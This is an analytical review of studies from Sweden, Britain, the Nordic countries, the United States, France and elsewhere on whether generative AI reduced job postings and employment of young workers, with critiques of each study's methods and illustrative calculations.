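A chart that circulated widely in late 2025 showed that American share prices had risen by more than 70% since November 2022 while job openings had fallen by more than 30%, and AI was the suspected cause. Lodefalk and colleagues drew the same chart for Sweden and found a similar pattern. Swedish postings peaked in mid-2022 and then fell through 2023 and 2024 in all four quartiles of the AI exposure ranking, including the one that contains roofers and construction labourers. The fall began around April 2022, when Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, raised interest rates for the first time in that cycle, seven months before ChatGPT was released.

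A fall in all occupations says little about AI, so the economists asked whether exposed occupations fell further than others, and when. They used 4.6 million advertisements published on Platsbanken between January 2020 and February 2026, and counted them by month for 369 occupations. To rank the occupations, they used a Swedish index that links AI's results on standard tests to the work each occupation involves. The most exposed quarter contains 91 occupations, among them software developers, statisticians and economists. In simplified form, they estimated:

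ln(postings) = usual level for the occupation + national level that month + β₁ × (exposed occupation, from April 2022) + β₂ × (exposed occupation, from December 2022)

β₁ measures the gap that opened between exposed and other occupations when rates began to rise. β₂ measures how much wider the gap became after ChatGPT's release. If AI caused the whole gap, β₁ should be about zero and β₂ clearly negative. The estimates were −0.127 for β₁ and −0.062 for β₂, and only the first was statistically significant. In percentages, exposed occupations lost about 12% of their postings relative to others from April 2022, and about 6% more after ChatGPT.

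Lodefalk and colleagues conclude that the fall in postings matches the rise in interest rates better than the arrival of AI. The first estimate supports part of this, because ChatGPT cannot have caused a gap that opened before anyone could use it. The second estimate is not statistically significant, but its margin of error runs from a fall of about 13% to a rise of about 1%, so it does not rule out an AI effect as large as the earlier gap.

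The timing test can only rule out AI as the cause of a fall in job postings before ChatGPT's release. The Riksbank kept raising rates until September 2023, when they reached 4%, so ten of the 17 months over which it raised them came after the release. Firms also take time to react to higher rates. A further fall in 2023 could therefore come from AI or from interest rates, and the regression cannot separate the two effects.

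Sweden is no better than the United States for separating the effect of ChatGPT on job postings from that of rising interest rates, because the Riksbank started raising rates a month after the Federal Reserve. Norway's central bank started in September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT's release, so the same test on Norwegian postings would have twice as long a period of rising rates before ChatGPT as the Swedish one.

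### How the Swedish result changes with the method

The estimates depend heavily on how the economists measured exposure and which occupations they compared. The table gives both coefficients for six versions of the regression. The American scores come from Eloundou and colleagues, mapped to Swedish occupation codes.

| Exposure measure and comparison | From April 2022 (β₁) | Further change from December 2022 (β₂) |
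| --- | --- | --- |
| Swedish index, basic version | −0.127 | −0.062 |
| Swedish index, allowing exposed occupations their own steady trend | −0.068 | +0.018 |
| Swedish index, comparing occupations within the same broad group | −0.039 | −0.032 |
| American scores, basic version | −0.022 | −0.096 |
| American scores, with separate trends | +0.029 | −0.028 |
| American scores, within the same broad group | +0.037 | −0.066 |

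Only two of these 12 estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level. One (−0.127) suggests that the gap began with the rate rise, and the other (−0.096) suggests that it began with ChatGPT's release. The two measures rank most occupations alike, so the timing depends on the small share of occupations that they rank differently.

Lodefalk and colleagues think the measures disagree because the Swedish index covers a broader range of AI, including systems from before ChatGPT, whereas Eloundou and colleagues scored tasks specifically for software like ChatGPT. Their explanation is awkward for their own main conclusion because, if it is right, the fall appears after ChatGPT's release when the measure designed for generative AI is used.

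The versions with separate trends weaken both the interest-rate and the ChatGPT explanations. When the economists let the gap between exposed and other occupations widen at a steady rate over the whole period, it widened by about 0.3% a month, and neither April nor December 2022 stood out. A gap that had been growing slowly since 2020 would fit the data about as well as a sudden drop when interest rates rose, and neither explanation can account for a decline that began that early.

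Six of eight further checks also found no significant extra fall after ChatGPT's release, including one that left out IT occupations. The other two did find a significant extra fall. One used an index of all kinds of AI (−0.091), and the other compared the most exposed third of occupations, instead of the most exposed quarter, with the rest (−0.081).

The comparison also fails a basic requirement of difference-in-differences, that the two groups moved in parallel beforehand. In the 26 months before the first rate rise, the monthly gap between exposed and other occupations showed no steady trend, but it fluctuated more than chance would explain. Exposed occupations apparently react differently to changes in the wider economy, such as the pandemic and the recovery from it.

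Lodefalk and colleagues tested how badly the parallel-trends assumption could fail before their result disappeared. They estimated the average gap after ChatGPT at −0.169, measured against February 2020. They then allowed for the possibility that the gap would have kept shifting without AI, as it had before. The result disappears if these later shifts from one period to the next were more than a quarter of the largest earlier one. If the largest earlier shift had been 8%, for example, the result would survive only if later shifts were under 2%. The pandemic recovery, an energy crisis and a steep rise in interest rates all fell within these years, so it's hard to be confident that the later shifts were that small.

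The paper's two tests of interest rates are also hard to reconcile. If higher rates opened the gap, exposed occupations should react most to them. Lodefalk and colleagues checked this by comparing each occupation's postings in January to March 2022 with those in May to November 2022, after the first rate rise but before ChatGPT. The fall in postings had almost no correlation with AI exposure (0.04). They take this as evidence that the effects of interest rates and AI are distinct, but it doesn't explain why the most exposed quarter of occupations fell behind from April. These occupations may have already lost ground by the start of 2022. The main regression compares the months after April with the whole period since 2020, so it would count that earlier loss as an effect of the rate rise. It is also possible that only the top quarter reacted, which a correlation across all occupations could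 miss.

The largest effect in the study appears when the economists split occupations by whether people can do the work from home. Among occupations where they can, those exposed to AI had no extra fall in job postings after ChatGPT (−0.005). Among the rest, exposed occupations had an extra fall of about 21% (−0.233). The economists suggest that remote work reduces the impact of AI. However, most exposed occupations are office jobs that people can do at home, so the second estimate probably rests on a small group of unusual occupations.

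The same economists also studied Swedish employment records and found signs that firms were employing fewer young people in exposed occupations.

### Britain

Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, found clearer signs of an AI effect in the United Kingdom. His study uses data from Revelio Labs, the company whose résumé records Hosseini and Lichtinger used for the United States. *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), an interview, covers his method. Klein Teeselink gave each firm the average exposure score of its workers. He compared more and less exposed firms, and more and less exposed occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release.

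Before the release, the two groups had similar trends in staff numbers, new openings and pay. Afterwards they gradually diverged, and exposed firms and occupations hired fewer people, paid less and employed fewer juniors than the others. Almost all of the divergence came from high-wage industries and occupations. In low-wage industries, exposed firms did no worse than the rest.

Later writers quote very different figures for the size of the effect, but both could be right. Hernæs and Kostøl report that employment was 0.3% lower for each standard deviation of exposure. Pedro Serôdio, in *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*, reports that the study covered 75 million periods of employment and that "maximally exposed" firms had cut total employment by 4.5% after 18 months, which is 15 times the first figure. If a maximally exposed firm is one where AI could help with every task,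 and it is being compared with a firm where AI could help with none, the two might well be 15 standard deviations apart. Few real firms are close to either extreme, and the difference between an ordinary firm and a somewhat more exposed one would then be much nearer to 0.3%.

Klein Teeselink told Singh that the result could all reflect uncertainty rather than AI having replaced people. A firm that doesn't know whether it will need an analyst in three years may put off hiring one now, even if AI does none of the analyst's work today. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggested something similar for American firms.

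Aggregate British figures look less worrying. Serôdio notes that employment in the most exposed British occupations has grown faster than in less exposed ones, and that the steepest falls in employment among 16- to 24-year-olds were in transport, retail, hospitality and communications, which he describes as having the lowest exposure scores. He also cites a survey in which British firms estimated that AI had reduced their employment by 0.14% over three years. Firms in the United States, Germany and Australia also gave estimates close to zero. But managers may not see AI as the reason they never opened a vacancy, so such surveys could miss the kind of hesitation Klein Teeselink describes.

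These figures don't refute his study, because employment can grow faster in exposed occupations than in others even if AI has slowed that growth. For example, if AI cut employment growth in exposed occupations from 4% to 2% a year, it would still exceed a growth rate of 1% in other occupations.

Other changes in Britain could also have hidden an effect on young people. Since 2020 the government has raised minimum wages for young workers and added employment rules that, according to Serôdio, make it more expensive to take someone on for a trial. These changes matter most in shops, bars and restaurants, which have little exposure to AI and therefore belong to the comparison group. If they reduced junior hiring there, the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs would be smaller than the true effect of AI. In the figures below, which are invented, AI cuts junior hiring in exposed jobs by 8%:

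| Change in junior hiring | Without the new wage rules | With the new wage rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed jobs | −8% | −8% |
| Less exposed jobs | 0% | −5% |
| Measured effect of AI | −8 points | −3 points |

If US wage floors had not changed in the same way, an American study would not need this adjustment. The British estimate would then look smaller than the American one even if employers in both countries had reacted to AI in the same way.

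### Remote work in four English-speaking countries

Working from home spread just before generative AI did, and in largely the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that many studies have mistaken the effects of one for those of the other. They used 407 million online job postings and 243 million records of new hires from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The rankings of occupations by exposure to generative AI and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

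The two economists measured the share of postings that asked for no more than three years' experience and the share of new hires who went into junior jobs. When they examined AI and remote work separately, an occupation two standard deviations more exposed to either one had lost about 3 percentage points in the posting share and about 5 points in the hiring share by 2025. When they put both exposure measures into the same regression, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they could not distinguish from zero.

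Their explanation is that juniors are an investment. In simplified form, a firm's yearly gain from a junior is:

gain = junior's output − senior time spent on supervision − junior's pay + (chance that the junior becomes a senior × value of a senior to the firm)

Remote work leaves the junior's own output and pay alone but can worsen the other two terms, as in this invented example:

| Per year | In the office | Mostly remote |
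| --- | --- | --- |
| Junior's output | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Senior time spent on supervision | −£16,000 | −£20,000 |
| Junior's pay | −£28,000 | −£28,000 |
| Chance of becoming a senior × value | 25% × £40,000 = £10,000 | 15% × £40,000 = £6,000 |
| Gain to the firm | £6,000 | −£2,000 |

In the office, the firm hires the junior despite losing £4,000 a year on their current work, because it expects a trained senior later. With remote work, supervision takes longer and the junior learns more slowly, so the firm hires someone experienced instead. Field studies support both steps. In one that Lambert and Schindler cite, software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback on their code, and the youngest gained most from it.

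The two economists also looked at what employers did, without relying on exposure scores. They matched firms whose mix of occupations made them equally likely to adopt remote work and AI, then compared those that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with those that had not. The firms that offered remote work hired relatively fewer juniors between 2023 and 2025, by about as much as the exposure scores had predicted.

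The measures of remote work and AI exposure overlap so much that a regression can attribute an effect to whichever one is measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and found that the AI scores would need to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result by mistake. The timing is harder to explain, because offices emptied in 2020 but the share of junior hires fell sharply only after 2022. The labour shortages of 2021 and 2022 may have delayed the change, since firms that couldn't find experienced staff had to hire juniors. Firms used to remote work may also have found it easier to start using AI, in which case some of the apparent effect of remote work is really an effect of AI.

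Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of postings up to 2025, which would not change if AI reduced junior and senior postings by the same proportion. Their study therefore does not contradict the Swedish finding about remote work as directly as it seems to. The Swedish economists counted all advertisements and found a fall after ChatGPT only in occupations where people can't work from home, while Lambert and Schindler found that the junior share fell most in occupations where people can. Firms in remote-friendly occupations could keep the number of advertisements steady while asking for more experience, which would produce both results.

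The overlap with remote work is a problem for the British study too. The firms Klein Teeselink finds most affected are in software, finance and professional services, where hybrid work is common, and according to Serôdio the effects were largest in London. If remote work explains part of the fall in junior hiring, a country where staff went back to the office should see a smaller fall, even if its firms use AI just as much.

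### Employment protection in 39 countries

According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey then analysed hundreds of millions of postings in 39 countries from before and after ChatGPT's release. Postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations where AI could automate many tasks, such as data entry and basic administration. The fall was larger in countries with stricter employment protection and smaller in countries with better digital infrastructure.

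The university's summary gives no margin of error for the 6.1% and no figures for strict and less strict countries, so it supports a claim about the direction of the difference but not its size. The 6.1% is also not comparable with the American estimate of 12% to 18% by Liu and colleagues, who compared occupations that AI could replace with others that were equally exposed.

Klein Teeselink and Carey think employment protection matters because firms are uncertain. In a hypothetical example, a firm expects a new employee to bring in a profit of €5,000 a year for five years, but sees a 50% chance that AI will be able to do the whole job after two years, in which case it would dismiss the employee.

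| | Dismissal costs €5,000 | Dismissal costs €40,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit in the first two years | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Later profit if AI can't do the job (50% × €15,000) | €7,500 | €7,500 |
| Cost of dismissal if AI can (50%) | −€2,500 | −€20,000 |
| Expected gain from hiring | €15,000 | −€2,500 |

Without AI, the firm would hire in both countries and expect to gain €25,000. With AI, it still hires where dismissal is cheap but advertises no job where dismissal is expensive. AI has not taken over any work in either country, so a researcher who concluded from the missing postings that it had would be wrong. The error would be greatest in the countries with the strictest dismissal laws.

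The pattern could also come from arithmetic, without any difference in how much labour firms want. Where employment protection is strict, people change jobs less often, so firms need fewer hires to keep their staff at the same size. For example, two countries might each have 1,000 workers, with 200 leaving their jobs every year in the first and 100 in the second. If employers in both countries reduce their staff to 990 by hiring less, hiring falls from 200 to 190 in the first country and from 100 to 90 in the second. Employment falls by 1% in both, but hiring falls by 5% in the first and 10% in the second. Postings would show the same difference if they follow hiring.

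This may help to reconcile the 39-country result with employment data. Using résumés from large firms, Bagnoli and colleagues found that early-career employment in more exposed jobs fell by similar amounts in the United States and the European Union. Employment can fall equally in both places while postings fall by a larger percentage in Europe, so an American estimate of the fall in postings can't be converted into European job losses without knowing how often people change jobs in each place.

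Job postings fell less in countries with better digital infrastructure, which is harder to explain. AI use is more common in European countries where more people work on computers, so if firms were cutting postings because AI was already doing the work, well-connected countries should have had larger falls. The smaller falls fit the idea that firms are cutting postings more because they are unsure how AI will affect their staffing than because it is replacing workers, since firms with more experience of digital tools may be less unsure. They would also fit a stronger productivity effect, if such firms use AI to expand. The difference could also come from the data, because employers in countries with weaker infrastructure may still be moving their recruitment online.

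Klein Teeselink and Carey cover 39 countries, more than any of the robot studies that tested national features. But rich countries tend to differ from poorer ones in both employment protection and digital infrastructure, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Differences in how well online advertisements cover each country's labour market, and in how accurately software assigns an occupation to each advertisement, could also distort the comparison.

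The most original part of the study examines which tasks AI takes over, rather than how many. For example, a human resources specialist may fill in forms and settle disputes between staff. If AI does the forms, the remaining work is harder, fewer people can do it, and pay rises. If AI does the demanding part of a job, as may be happening to junior software engineers, more people can do what remains and pay falls. Klein Teeselink and Carey found this pattern when they compared jobs with the same number of exposed tasks. An exposure score that only counts tasks would miss this difference.

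The same technology can also affect countries differently because people with the same job title do different tasks. If human resources staff in one country spent most of their time on paperwork and those in another mostly handled disputes, AI that does paperwork would change the first job much more than the second, even though most studies would give both the same score, based on US data.

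## Payroll and register studies of young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records and government registers show whom firms employed, so they are not distorted by job advertisements that never led to a hire. They also record workers' ages, so they show whether a firm employs fewer 24-year-olds than it used to. Economists have run much the same test on such records in the United States and several Nordic countries, and the results differ.

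### The American payroll study

In August 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative decline in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI. The title refers to the possibility that young workers will feel the effects of AI before anyone else.

In records from the payroll company ADP, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older workers in those occupations grew by 6% to 9%. In less exposed occupations, such as nursing aides, young people's employment grew about as fast as older people's.

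Those figures could reflect trouble at particular firms. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared groups of workers inside the same firm. In simplified form, they estimated this equation separately for each age group:

ln(expected number of workers) = α(firm, exposure group) + β(firm, month) + γ(exposure group, month)

The exposure groups are the five quintiles of the exposure ranking. The term α is the firm's usual number of workers in each group. The term β captures anything that affects the whole firm in a given month, such as a lost contract or a hiring freeze. What remains is γ, the change in one exposure group since October 2022 compared with the least exposed group. An invented firm shows the calculation:

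| Workers aged 22 to 25 at one firm | October 2022 | September 2025 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most exposed fifth of occupations | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Least exposed fifth | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |

The firm has cut its young staff by 10% in the least exposed group and 25% in the most exposed group. The regression uses the 10% fall to measure the firm's general decline, so γ captures only the additional fall in the most exposed group. Since 0.75 / 0.90 is 0.83, that group is 17% smaller than it would have been if it had kept pace with the least exposed group, and γ is ln(0.83), or about −0.18. A firm whose young workers all belong to one exposure group adds nothing to the estimate, because it has no second group to compare them with.

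For workers aged 22 to 25, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 15 log points (a log point is a change of 0.01 in a logarithm). The estimates for other ages were much smaller and not statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap as a 16% decline, but it is a 14% decline, because e^−0.15 is 0.86. The 16% figure matches the amount by which the least exposed group outgrew the most exposed one.

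The August 2026 revision, with data to June 2026, gives 19%, but this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 16%. It compares the two most exposed fifths of occupations with the other three, across all firms and without the firm-by-month term. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do report that the gap has widened steadily since they first measured it.

The economists found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. The employment gap among young workers arose mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left, and base pay barely moved. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to take over tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly worked with AI. The economists classified the occupations using records of conversations with the chatbot Claude, which show whether users hand over a whole task or work through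 it with the chatbot.

One explanation for why age matters is that AI is better at replacing knowledge from books than knowledge from experience, and new graduates have mostly the first kind. This explanation fits less well in occupations with few graduates, where the gap between exposed and less exposed workers extended up to age 40, so experience seems to have protected people less.

#### How well the American result has held up

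In the November version, the gap remained when the economists left out technology firms, computer occupations and jobs that people can do from home. It appeared both in occupations with many graduates and in those with few. Exposure scores did not predict young people's employment in earlier years, including when unemployment surged at the start of the pandemic.

The August revision is more cautious. The gap shrinks when the economists control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI, so a generally poor market for new graduates could explain part of it. The pattern is also stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, although government administrative records show some signs of it.

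Other studies using the main US household survey have reached different results. Lodefalk and colleagues list a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag that found unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than elsewhere. They also list Massenkoff and McCrory's finding that people aged 22 to 25 had become 14% less likely to find a job in exposed occupations, which they class as only suggestive. Both findings can be true because unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work.

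### Finland

Kauhanen and Rouvinen repeated the American analysis with data from Finland's Incomes Register, to which employers report almost all wages. As in the American study, they included only private firms and used the same exposure scores and equation. Their data cover about 1.29 million people a month and end in September 2025, as do the data in the November version of the American study.

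They found no effect. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 varied seasonally around its October 2022 level. Employment of those aged 26 to 30 declined slightly after 2023, but by similar amounts in the most and least exposed occupations. The number of employees over 50 rose by nearly 20%, also with little difference between exposure groups. Within firms, young people's employment if anything grew in more exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Ranking occupations by how much people use Claude for their tasks, or by how far that use replaces the worker, gave the same result. Total earnings did not diverge either.

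The charts of all workers are the strongest part of this evidence because they include almost everyone. The regression covers fewer people because Kauhanen and Rouvinen followed the American rules and kept only firms with at least ten employees in every age group in every month. This excludes a company with 200 staff if only eight of them are aged 22 to 25. In a country as small as Finland, the rule probably leaves mainly the largest employers.

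Kauhanen and Rouvinen think structural and policy factors probably protected young Finns, but they did not test this. Sweden is a useful check because its labour market works similarly.

### Sweden

Lodefalk and colleagues, who also studied job advertisements, used the Swedish tax agency's monthly record of all employees from January 2019 to June 2025. They compared the most exposed quarter of occupations with the other three quarters within the same employer. By the first half of 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quarter had fallen by 5.5% relative to the rest.

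That is the figure most people quote. Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the fall was only 1.0%, because there was almost no fall until 2024. The average fall was 1.6% for young women and 0.7% for young men. About a third of that difference arose because women work in different exposed occupations from men.

#### Trends before ChatGPT

As with the Swedish job advertisements, exposed and other occupations did not move in parallel before ChatGPT was released. A joint test rejects parallel trends for all six age groups, which would usually be a serious problem.

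How serious it is depends on the age group. The regressions use between 12 and 30 million observations each, so the test picks up even tiny departures from zero. The economists also fitted a straight line through the gaps from 2019 to 2021 and extended it to 2025, to see how much of the later change the old trend could explain:

| Age | Change by the first half of 2025 | Change if the earlier trend had simply continued |
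| --- | --- | --- |
| 22–25 | −5.5% | +0.4% |
| 26–30 | −4.9% | +0.7% |
| 31–34 | −1.3% | +1.0% |
| 35–40 | −0.9% | +0.7% |
| 41–49 | −0.4% | +1.3% |
| 50 and over | +1.3% | +1.9% |

For the youngest workers, the earlier trend was slightly upward, so it cannot explain the fall. The gaps before ChatGPT never exceeded about 1.6% in either direction at any age, far less than 5.5%. For workers over 50, the earlier trend alone would have produced a larger gain than was observed. The failed test therefore casts more doubt on the claim that older Swedes have gained from AI than on the claim that young ones have lost.

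#### Workers without an occupation code

The occupation codes are a bigger worry. Sweden's monthly pay records show who works where, but the occupation comes from a separate register that appears once a year, and the latest one available to the economists was for 2023. For later months they used each worker's most recent code. Workers with no code at all dropped out of the analysis. The table sets the share of missing workers beside the estimated gap:

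| Period | Gap for ages 22 to 25 | Workers of all ages without an occupation code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second half of 2022 | −1.3% | About 10% |
| First half of 2023 | +1.1% | About 10% |
| Second half of 2023 | +0.5% | About 10% |
| First half of 2024 | −2.9% | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | −5.5% | 20% |

The fall began in the same half-year that codes started to go missing. Missing and outdated codes can produce such a pattern even when employment hasn't changed. Imagine a bank with 100 analysts aged 22 to 25. Every year 25 turn 26 or leave, and the bank hires 25 new graduates, so the true number stays at 100. By 2025, 50 of the 100 analysts have arrived since the last register. Suppose 20 of these have no code, and the other 30 still have the code of the shop job they had as students. The data then show 50 analysts and 30 young shop assistants at the bank, so exposed employment appears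 to have halved and less exposed employment to have grown.

Most of the bank's older analysts were already analysts in 2023, so their recorded numbers would be about right. Outdated codes would therefore create false declines that are largest among the youngest workers and shrink with age, the same pattern as in the Swedish estimates.

Lodefalk and colleagues argue the opposite, that coding a new graduate to an old student job would weaken the measured pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the example. They also point out that only 13% of young people who first appeared in the records in 2023 worked in the most exposed quarter of occupations, compared with 28% of all workers, so most of the missing newcomers would have been in less exposed jobs. That argument is reasonable for first jobs, but it does not cover people who move from a student job to a graduate one.

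The raw Swedish numbers suggest the problem is real. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations fell 44% between October 2022 and early 2025, compared with 11% in other occupations. The comparable American fall was 6%. The economists acknowledge in a chart note that missing codes explain part of the decline since 2024. Elsewhere they defend their findings as strongest in 2023, when the codes were most complete, but their event study shows no fall that year.

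#### A formula that shrinks the estimate

Another feature of the Swedish method, its treatment of groups with no workers, probably makes the fall look too small. About 70% of the study's groups of young workers are empty. Lodefalk and colleagues took the logarithm of employment plus one, so an empty group becomes ln(1), or 0. The American and Finnish economists used Poisson regression, which can handle empty groups without adding one.

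Suppose ten employers have staff in exposed occupations. Seven employ no young people in these jobs in either period, and the other three each go from six young workers to five. The total falls from 18 to 15, or 17%. The Swedish formula adds one to each count before taking logs, so the change is ln(6) − ln(7) = −0.154 at each of the three employers and zero at the other seven. The average is −0.046, so a 17% fall appears as a fall of less than 5%.

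The out-of-date codes probably exaggerate the Swedish decline, while the formula understates it, and nobody yet knows which effect is larger. Lodefalk and colleagues plan to run the Poisson version, and a newer occupation register would help even more. Until then, the estimated 5.5% decline is weak evidence that Sweden follows the American pattern, and its size can't safely be compared with the American 16%.

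### Norway

Norwegian employers report occupation along with pay every month, so Norway's register does not have the Swedish problem. Hernæs and Kostøl used its data up to February 2026. They first examined the occupations that had attracted attention in the US and found much the same pattern in Norway. The number of software developers aged 21 to 30 fell by about 18% relative to the population of that age, while the number aged 31 to 40 kept rising. The pattern was weaker among customer service agents and absent among electricians and home health aides.

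The pattern disappeared when all occupations were ranked by exposure. Employment of people aged 21 to 30 in the most exposed fifth kept up with employment in the least exposed fifth. Comparing workers within the same firm gave a gap of about +1%, which was not distinguishable from zero. Young software developers are a small part of the most exposed fifth, which also includes office clerks, sales representatives and policy officials, so looking only at well-known occupations can make a problem limited to a few occupations look general.

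Hernæs and Kostøl also copied the American design exactly, with full-time workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that met the same size rules. The gap between the most and least exposed groups has averaged only 3 log points since October 2022, because the two groups moved together until early 2025. The most exposed group fell behind from that spring, and by February 2026 the gap was about 35 log points, or a relative fall of about 30%. That is larger than the gap in the November 2025 version of the American study.

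The American effect may have reached Norway about two years late, or the figures may be noise from a small sample. The late gap rests on ten months of data, and the margin of error for the average since ChatGPT's release runs from a 14% fall to an 8% rise, which includes both zero and a figure close to the American estimate. The full population aged 21 to 30 shows no such gap, which counts against a large effect. But losses among the youngest workers at large firms could be hidden in that wider group if people in their late twenties, or smaller firms, were doing well.

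The result for ages 21 to 30 is also less precise than it looks. If exposed and less exposed occupations would have moved in parallel without AI, the true gap lies between −2% and +7%. But they did not move in parallel before ChatGPT, when the gap swung by 11 to 18 log points depending on age. When Hernæs and Kostøl allowed later disturbances to be as large as the worst earlier one, the range widened to between a fall of about 38% and a rise of about 74%. The same doubt applies to any estimate built on these comparisons, whether or not it shows an effect.

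*Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Facius and Iacono, 2026), a separate Norwegian study, covers a longer period before ChatGPT, using registers from 2015 to March 2025. It used three designs: the comparison within firms, a comparison of exposed occupations with a weighted mix of others that had followed the same path before ChatGPT, and one based on differences between firms in their mix of jobs. The estimates for young workers were negative, as in America, but small and not statistically significant.

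Facius and Iacono then repeated their analysis using a false, earlier release date for ChatGPT. A sound method should show no effect at that date, but they found larger effects there than at the real date for most age groups. This suggests that exposed occupations had already been on a different path for years. However, their data end just as the gap that Hernæs and Kostøl found at large firms began to open, so they could not have detected it.

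### Denmark

All these studies infer AI's effects from the kind of work people do, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) know which Danish workplaces introduced it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, office clerks, software developers and teachers. The 2024 survey has answers from 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

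Denmark shows the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations as the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. These workplaces did not differ from others in employment, total pay, jobs created or cut, or the mix of people they hired and lost. The same was true for young workers, and for workplaces that also provided their own chatbot and training. For individual users, the effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the economists could rule out average effects above 2%.

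Low use does not explain the null result. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 93% of workers had tried them at work and 28% used them every day. In these workplaces, 19% of all workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks.

If the decline in young people's employment is just as large in workplaces that do not promote AI, something other than those workplaces' own use of AI must be contributing to it. Obvious candidates include the end of the pandemic boom in digital services, higher interest rates, and a change in what young people want to do, such as the fall in searches for exposed apprenticeships in Switzerland.

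But the comparison can miss effects of AI that reach both kinds of workplace. Many Danes use chatbots at work without their employer's encouragement, so the study compares heavier use with lighter use rather than with no use. Firms without chatbots may also hire fewer juniors in anticipation of AI. Hernæs and Kostøl add that firms using AI may take business from firms that don't, as French firms that bought robots did.

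Hosseini and Lichtinger did find fewer junior workers at American firms that had adopted AI, but they counted firms as adopters if they had advertised for AI integrators. Recruiting an integrator is a bigger step than letting staff use a chatbot, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements are a good guide to who uses the tools. The two findings may describe different kinds of firms.

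The Danish results also weaken the popular explanation that American and Nordic findings differ because of labor rules and the speed of AI adoption. Hiring and firing are about as easy in Denmark as in the United States, and Danish workers took up chatbots at similar rates. If flexible rules and fast adoption were enough to make AI displace young workers, it should have happened in Denmark.

### France

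French records separate hires from departures more clearly than the data in most of the other studies. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) reported in *Generative AI*, a post for the French central bank, that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations where generative AI could do or assist with more of the work. Fewer contracts ended too. Firms that said they used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

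Hiring can fall by a quarter while employment stays the same. Suppose firms employ 100 young people in exposed jobs on permanent contracts, and 30 leave and 30 join each year. If only 22 leave, firms need to hire only 22 to keep 100 workers, which is 27% fewer than before.

AI could be the cause, if firms hired less and staff then stayed because there were few openings elsewhere. The cause could also be a slowdown like the one Iscenko and Curto Millet describe for the United States, in which people stay in their jobs and leave fewer posts to fill.

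In the French press, Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hires in office occupations. These figures are easy to misread as job losses. They measure hiring, which fell partly because some people stayed with their old employer instead of signing a new contract.

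### Germany and Korea

*AI in Demand*, a 2025 paper by Storm and colleagues, combines official German employment records with vacancy data. According to Kauhanen and Rouvinen, the paper found no meaningful displacement on average, but workers with deep knowledge of their field gained while others faced a higher risk of losing their jobs. Juniors are often in the second group, so the German result is compatible with the American one. It does not test the American result, however, because it divides workers by expertise rather than age. A 50-year-old in a routine office job also counts as a non-expert, and a highly trained 28-year-old may not.

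The most alarming figures come from Korea, where the number of young people in work fell by 285,000 between 2022 and 2026, with 94% of the decline in sectors highly exposed to AI. These figures are also the hardest to interpret, because Korea's young population is shrinking and the number in work would have fallen even if the same share of young people had jobs.

A shrinking population should reduce youth employment by roughly the same percentage in every sector, so it cannot easily explain why 94% of the loss fell in exposed sectors. Unless those sectors employed almost all young Koreans to begin with, something else must have changed, though not necessarily because of AI. The figures count jobs by industry, so a cleaner at a software company counts as exposed, while an office clerk at a hospital may not. A slump in technology or finance would also show up in the same sectors as an AI effect,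 and the Korean data have no equivalent of the within-firm comparison that American and Nordic economists used to separate the two.

### The same test on both sides of the Atlantic

The MIT study *Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli and colleagues, applies one design to résumés from a single source for both the United States and the European Union, whereas every comparison so far sets one team's data against another's. Junior employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 5.28% in the United States and by 4.04% in the EU.

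The American and European figures differ by just over one percentage point. If European labour laws or slower adoption had shielded young workers from AI, the European figure should have been much closer to zero. Among the evidence on generative AI, this is the best reason to think that the pattern is not limited to the US.

The study's sample limits how far that conclusion goes. It covers large firms, which tend to adopt AI early and often operate on both continents, with the same software and perhaps the same hiring plans. It leaves out small firms, where national differences might matter more.

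The data also do not record seniority, so the researchers have to infer it from résumés. A firm that renames its "junior analysts" as "analysts" could appear to have lost juniors. Employers may use job titles differently in different countries, which would affect the comparison between the United States and Europe more than either figure alone.

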